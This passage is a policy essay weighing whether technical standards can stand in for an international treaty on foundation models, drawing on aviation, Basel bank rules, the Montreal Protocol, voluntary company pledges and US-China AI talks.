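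In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. He told a conference there that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies. An action plan that China published the same day supports writing AI standards through ITU, ISO and IEC, so the proposal is not a plan for rival test methods. The organization would appeal to developing countries mainly for training and access to technology, and a host that supplies both would have considerable influence over what the members discuss.

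The United States had published its own AI plan three days earlier. In it, the US government promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including ITU, and complained that many of these bodies favoured burdensome rules. A developing country that wants help from both powers has some reason to prefer the UN, where it can accept help without seeming to pick a side.

### Where the UN has asked for binding rules

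UN texts on other technologies are less cautious. In 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that can select and attack people without human control and cannot be used in line with the laws of war. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. That month it also adopted a convention on cybercrime, which will bind the countries that ratify it. Three months earlier, many of the same governments had agreed to only one sentence on voluntary AI standards.

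The UN had reasons to choose standards over a treaty for foundation models. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the states whose armies use them. Negotiators could also build on a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, which lets states add new protocols, as they did in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people. Foundation models come mostly from companies and have mostly civilian uses, and there was no comparable convention to extend. A cybercrime treaty offered most governments the foreign help they wanted in catching criminals, whereas a treaty on foundation models would mainly restrain companies in two countries, both of which can refuse to sign.

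Calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons have not produced one, although governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. The group in charge works by consensus, so a single country can block the result. Its mandate is to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it will be binding.

At the General Assembly's opening in September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for a binding international agreement on "red lines" for AI in general by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). They wanted it to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have no such worldwide agreement.

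## Whether technical standards can take the place of a treaty

With no worldwide treaty expected soon, several writers have proposed relying on technical standards for much of AI governance. Peter Cihon made an early version of this proposal in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that international standards bodies know how to bring experts to agreement and spread the result across borders, and that shared standards could build trust between rival developers. Marchant argued the same year that AI was changing too fast for legislators, so most governance would have to come from soft law for the time being.

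OpenAI turned the idea into a diplomatic proposal on 21 September 2026, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Constantin reports that it proposes global standards led by the United States and modelled on aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

Cihon accepted that standards would not achieve every goal of AI policy, and Marchant treated weak enforcement as soft law's main defect. OpenAI also wants binding rules, though inside countries and not between them. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. But their points can be combined into a case for doing without a treaty:

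1. Standards bodies can write and revise rules faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, and fast enough to keep up with AI.
2. Rival countries that would never sign a treaty will help write the standards and will use them.
3. Companies will follow the standards even where no law requires it.
4. If voluntary compliance falls short, governments can make the standards binding later, each under its own law.
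5. Standards can therefore do for foundation models what a treaty would have done.

### Drafting times and the pace of AI

Treaties are not always slower to write. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced a convention on AI. Negotiators from its members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan, first met in April 2022. The Council's ministers adopted the text 25 months later, which is about as long as ISO's middle track. (An earlier committee had spent about two years on whether a convention was feasible.)

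| Text or event | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | First negotiating session, April 2022 | Adoption, May 2024 | 25 months |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 on data quality | Agreement to hold a ballot, April 2020 | Publication, 2024 | About 4 years |
| Singapore's ISO/IEC project on testing generative AI | Start, September 2025 | September 2028, on a 36-month track | 36 months |
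| Guidance from the network of government AI institutes | San Diego meeting, December 2025 | Completion, July 2026 | 7 months |
| AISI's simulated company networks | First model beats the small one, April 2026 | Two models beat the hardest one, reported 1 December 2026 | About 8 months |

The last row comes from AISI's tests of cyberattack skills. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the hardest network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result overstates what they could do to a well-guarded company. Even so, if a standards committee had started an 18-month project in April with the small network as its test of dangerous ability, the test would have been too easy before the committee was halfway through.

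Standards take effect sooner than treaties because nobody has to ratify them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's own members. A year after it opened for signature in September 2024, nobody had ratified it. Standards are usually easier to revise, too. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

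Treaty drafters can allow some changes to take effect without ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members can vote to phase out a listed chemical sooner. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. Six months after formal notice, the new date binds every member, including those that voted against it.

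Of the texts in the table, only the guidance from the government institutes was produced quickly, and it would probably carry little weight in trade law. How much the delay in the others matters depends on their content. A threshold for dangerous cyberattack skill might have been outdated by the end of the summer, while advice to record a model's computing budget was as sound in December as in April.

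### Whether rivals will join

American and Chinese experts write standards together even when their governments are fighting over technology. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss specifications with the company's staff. The Commerce Department changed the rules in June 2020 to allow these discussions, because barring them would have left the meetings to Huawei.

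However, a country that takes part in setting a standard is not bound to adopt it. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security method, WAPI. It suspended the plan under American pressure and proposed WAPI as an international standard, but in 2006 the national bodies in ISO and IEC rejected it in favour of a method that American companies supported. Chinese regulators later allowed phones with Wi-Fi onto the market if they also supported WAPI.

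The two governments have also begun to talk about AI directly. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to pose a national-security risk. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They have not yet settled on shared terminology. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

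Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

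All this is fairly good evidence that the two countries could share test methods, but much weaker evidence that they would accept limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. As the Shenzhen meeting approached, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The common severity scale OpenAI proposes would at least help the two sides decide when to use the channel.

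A small example from game theory shows why limits are harder than methods. Suppose the American developer of the imaginary model Alder has a Chinese rival. Each has a risky new model and can either hold it back until it is safer or release it now. The numbers show how good each outcome is, first for Alder's developer and then for the rival:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
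| **Alder's developer releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder's developer does better by releasing, whether or not the rival releases. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. The rival is in the same position, so both release and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A shared test method creates no such temptation, because neither company gains from publishing scores that nobody can compare.

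Holding back is worthwhile only if someone imposes an expected penalty of more than 2 points for a release. If inspectors catch only one forbidden release in four, the penalty has to exceed 8 points.

The companies could also enforce restraint on each other. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and both release in every round after the first breach. If δ is the chance of another round, holding back is worth 3 a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking the agreement is worth 5 at first and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Holding back is therefore the better choice if δ is more than one half. This works only if each company can see what the other has done, and standards for testing and reporting would help a great deal with that, even without a treaty. It stops working if one release could give a company a lasting lead, because there may then be no later round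 in which the other could retaliate.

OpenAI itself proposed limits in November, ten weeks after proposing standards that would not restrict releases. The November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, set off the dispute over perplexity. A company that respected such a limit would want to know that its rivals in other countries did too.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

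Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including on outside testing and security, and nine more joined over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent.

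The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection. The company may still guard its weights, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. But without public evidence, customers and foreign governments can't tell whether it does.

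At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. The frameworks were to include the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Four more companies joined later. In 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks.

The frameworks themselves were thin. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still have scored only about 52 percent. The criteria were probably demanding, since nearly half the available marks were for things that no company did. But most companies could probably have done much better just by borrowing from one another.

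Vague promises also make breaches hard to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had labelled the March version "experimental", and the promise did not specify whether an experimental version counts as a release.

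Voluntary pledges have had some effect. A dozen companies published frameworks that most of them had not had before, and California later required large developers to have them. But the argument for replacing a treaty with standards depends on nearly all the important companies complying, even when it is against their interests, and the scores are too low to support that. A single developer that ignores a shared rule about release can put everyone else at risk, even if all the others follow it.

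### Aviation standards rest on a treaty

If companies don't comply willingly, the argument depends on making standards binding later. Aviation, OpenAI's first example, has standards with real force. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which adopts standards on matters from pilots' licences to runway markings. A standard needs two-thirds of the votes on ICAO's governing council, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval.

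A state may depart from a standard, but under Article 38 it must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then tells the other states. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness if these meet the minimum standards. A country that falls below the minimum is no longer guaranteed that other states will recognise its licences and certificates.

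In 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors reported serious weaknesses in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines. ICAO fined no one, but it told other countries what it had found. In response, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.

OpenAI is right that countries keep their authority in the ICAO system, but they do so on terms they accepted in a treaty that came before the standards. A committee could adapt ICAO's documents to AI models without creating a duty to notify anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman also named as a model when he called for a US-led standards forum in July (SiliconANGLE, 2026), relies on treaties for its inspections too.

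### The Basel rules have no treaty

Bank regulation is a better precedent for using standards in place of a treaty. The central banks of the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it set a minimum for a bank's capital of 8 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Business loans counted in full and home loans usually at half, so a bank with $100 million of each had weighted assets of $150 million and needed $12 million of capital. More than 100 countries eventually put the rule into their own laws or regulations.

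It helped that bank supervisors could already close a bank that broke their rules, so they needed little or no new power to apply an agreed number. It also helped that the United States and Britain had announced a common rule in 1987. Japan's banks, which held much less capital, faced the prospect of having to meet that rule in New York and London anyway.

The arrangement's weakness is that a country can apply the rules loosely or late. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. The committee finished its latest major package in December 2017, but the EU began applying most of it only in January 2025. American regulators, under heavy pressure from banks, announced in September 2024 that they would rewrite their version.

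| | Aviation | Basel bank rules | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty behind the standards | Yes, since 1944 | None | None worldwide |
| Who can stop a firm at home | Aviation authorities | Bank supervisors | EU and Chinese authorities; no US federal law requires approval before release |
| What other countries can do | Refuse its aircraft | Restrict its branches | Bar the model, though downloaded copies are hard to keep out |
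| Must a state report its own departures? | Yes | No, but members review each other | No |

The Basel standards became binding in many countries without a treaty because each country had a regulator with the power to act. The United States largely lacks such a regulator for the most capable AI models. The EU could still do what London and New York did for banks, since a company that wants European customers has to follow European law. This might be the most realistic way for an evaluation standard to spread, but the EU would have no say over a model that an American or Chinese company used only in its own laboratories, where some of the most serious risks now arise.

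### What a treaty can do that a standard cannot

Four powers are available to states that sign a treaty and to nobody who writes a standard:

- States can forbid an activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from making or keeping chemical weapons, and they have to extend the ban to everyone on their territory. A standard may contain the words "shall not", but it cannot by itself oblige anyone to obey them.
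- States can bind themselves to one another. A US president can change the instructions to a government AI institute in an afternoon. To leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country has to give three months' notice and state its reasons.
- They can authorise inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed in advance to admit inspectors at short notice if another member suspects them. No member asked for such a visit in the convention's first 25 years, partly because an accusation of that kind is a serious diplomatic step.
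- They can impose consequences. The Montreal Protocol forbade its members to trade in the listed chemicals with countries that had not joined. This gave outsiders a commercial reason to sign, and by 2009 every UN member had.

States can also sign a treaty and use hardly any of these powers. The Council of Europe's convention applies in full to public authorities, but for private companies each country may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and countries need not apply it to national security. Members must require testing before first use "where appropriate" and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. Nothing in the text would prevent Alder's release or specify which tests its developer must run.

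Villalobos and Maas add that many of the convention's duties repeat existing international law and that it contains little about the most advanced models. Countries outside the original group can join only if all existing members consent. The convention is a weaker restraint on developers than the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is backed by a binding law.

### The case for a framework convention

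Villalobos and Maas propose a different treaty, a framework convention open to all countries. States would first accept general duties and set up a permanent conference, then add detail in later agreements called protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way.

They give three main reasons for using the method on AI. Countries that disagree about details may still sign something general. The same treaty can offer different countries what they want, such as limits on dangerous models or a share of AI's benefits, so they are less likely to form rival blocs with rival rules. Countries can also leave the details until they know more about the technology.

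The record of such conventions is mixed, as the dates Villalobos and Maas collected show:

| Convention | Later agreement | Years between their entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 0.3 |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 |

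Only the ozone protocol would have been fast enough for AI. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and DuPont, the largest of them, came to support international limits while developing substitutes. Foundation models also come from a few companies, which should make agreement easier. But these models have no substitute that companies could sell instead, and governments value them far more than they valued aerosol propellants.

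To avoid the long wait, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the first text would set specific duties and a way to check that members meet them. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. One of these could cover safety and the evaluation of models. Members could make access to their markets or to some of AI's benefits conditional on compliance.

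States can still fail to agree when a deadline forces them to meet. Villalobos and Maas cite a warning by the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück that states usually settle for a framework because they are already deadlocked, and then reach the same deadlock over the protocols. Some governments also treat the framework's general duties as all they need to do.

Red lines set early can become too broad as AI improves. Around 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested, as one red line, a ban on highly advanced AI that could carry out longer-range planning. By 2026 companies were selling agents that work through tasks lasting hours. Read literally, the ban might now cover ordinary coding assistants, and the members would have to amend it, ignore it or argue about what "longer-range" meant.

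### Objections to a treaty

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that the countries with the leading developers would need to join, and the United States rejects global governance of AI. A president who changed course would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty. Other countries could go ahead alone and put some pressure on American and Chinese companies by restricting access to their markets, but they could not inspect data centres in the United States.

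Compliance with a treaty is difficult to verify even between willing partners. Inspectors can count missiles, and a reactor is hard to hide, but a trained model fits on a few hard drives. Companies train models in large computing centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, so a treaty could limit training more easily than use. But the same machines also do ordinary work, and a limit on computing power can miss advanced models, as California's threshold does.

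Binding promises can also end. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it for years. But the treaty had lasted more than three decades and removed over 2,600 missiles, probably far more than a voluntary code would have achieved.

A treaty could still be useful despite these objections, but its supporters tend to compare existing standards with a hypothetical treaty. The existing treaty on AI requires very little of developers. A better one would need a definition of the dangerous ability, a reliable way to measure it and inspectors who understood the result. Diplomats can't supply any of these, so even a strong treaty would depend on the people who write evaluation standards.

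### Treaty limits and technical measurements

Under a middle view, governments set the duties and technical bodies supply the measurements. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that national laws should define what is acceptable and standards should specify how a company shows that it complies. They want every AI system to carry a machine-readable label, and they think governments could spread the use of these labels through their purchasing rules. They cite as a precedent the list of software components that suppliers to the US government began to provide after a 2021 executive order, without any treaty.

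Such a label would make systems easier to compare. But the proposed label covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so buyers couldn't use it to judge whether a model can break into a company's network. Purchasing rules also work much better for getting suppliers to disclose information than for stopping a release, since a company can decline to sell to the government.

The Montreal Protocol applies the same division of labour between countries. Chemicals damage ozone to different degrees, so the protocol gives each one a weight. For a group of chemicals, a country has to keep the total

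w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

below its limit, where m is the number of tonnes of each chemical and w is its weight. CFC-11, once common in refrigerators and foam, has a weight of 1. HCFC-22, which partly replaced such chemicals, has a weight of 0.055, so 100 tonnes of it count as only 5.5. Scientists estimated the weights, and governments bargained over the limits.

A treaty on foundation models could copy this approach. Its members might promise that no company on their territory will release a model above a certain level of cyberattack capability without approved safeguards, and let a technical body design the test. Negotiators could then argue about how much risk to accept without designing a benchmark themselves.

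A benchmark score is much less stable than the weight of a chemical. AISI found that models got better at cyberattacks when it gave them a larger computing budget, whereas the harm CFC-11 does is unaffected by how much a laboratory spends on studying it. Whoever sets the computing budget therefore partly decides which models are over the limit, and so takes over some of the negotiating that governments were supposed to do. The members could keep that decision for themselves and revise it by vote, as they do with the dates for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, but they would have to meet far more often.

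Someone must also have the power to act on an evaluation's result. American companies disagree about this even for domestic law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a model's release, while under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one. A treaty that required governments to stop dangerous releases would require the United States to adopt Anthropic's position on this point.

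The United States and China could start with a smaller step, a common severity scale for AI incidents. Standards bodies could develop it without a treaty, for use in the incident channel that the two governments already have on paper. If the scale worked, the governments could later sign a treaty to report every incident above a certain level to each other within, say, 24 hours. Each would learn whether the other keeps its word, and neither would have to slow its companies down.
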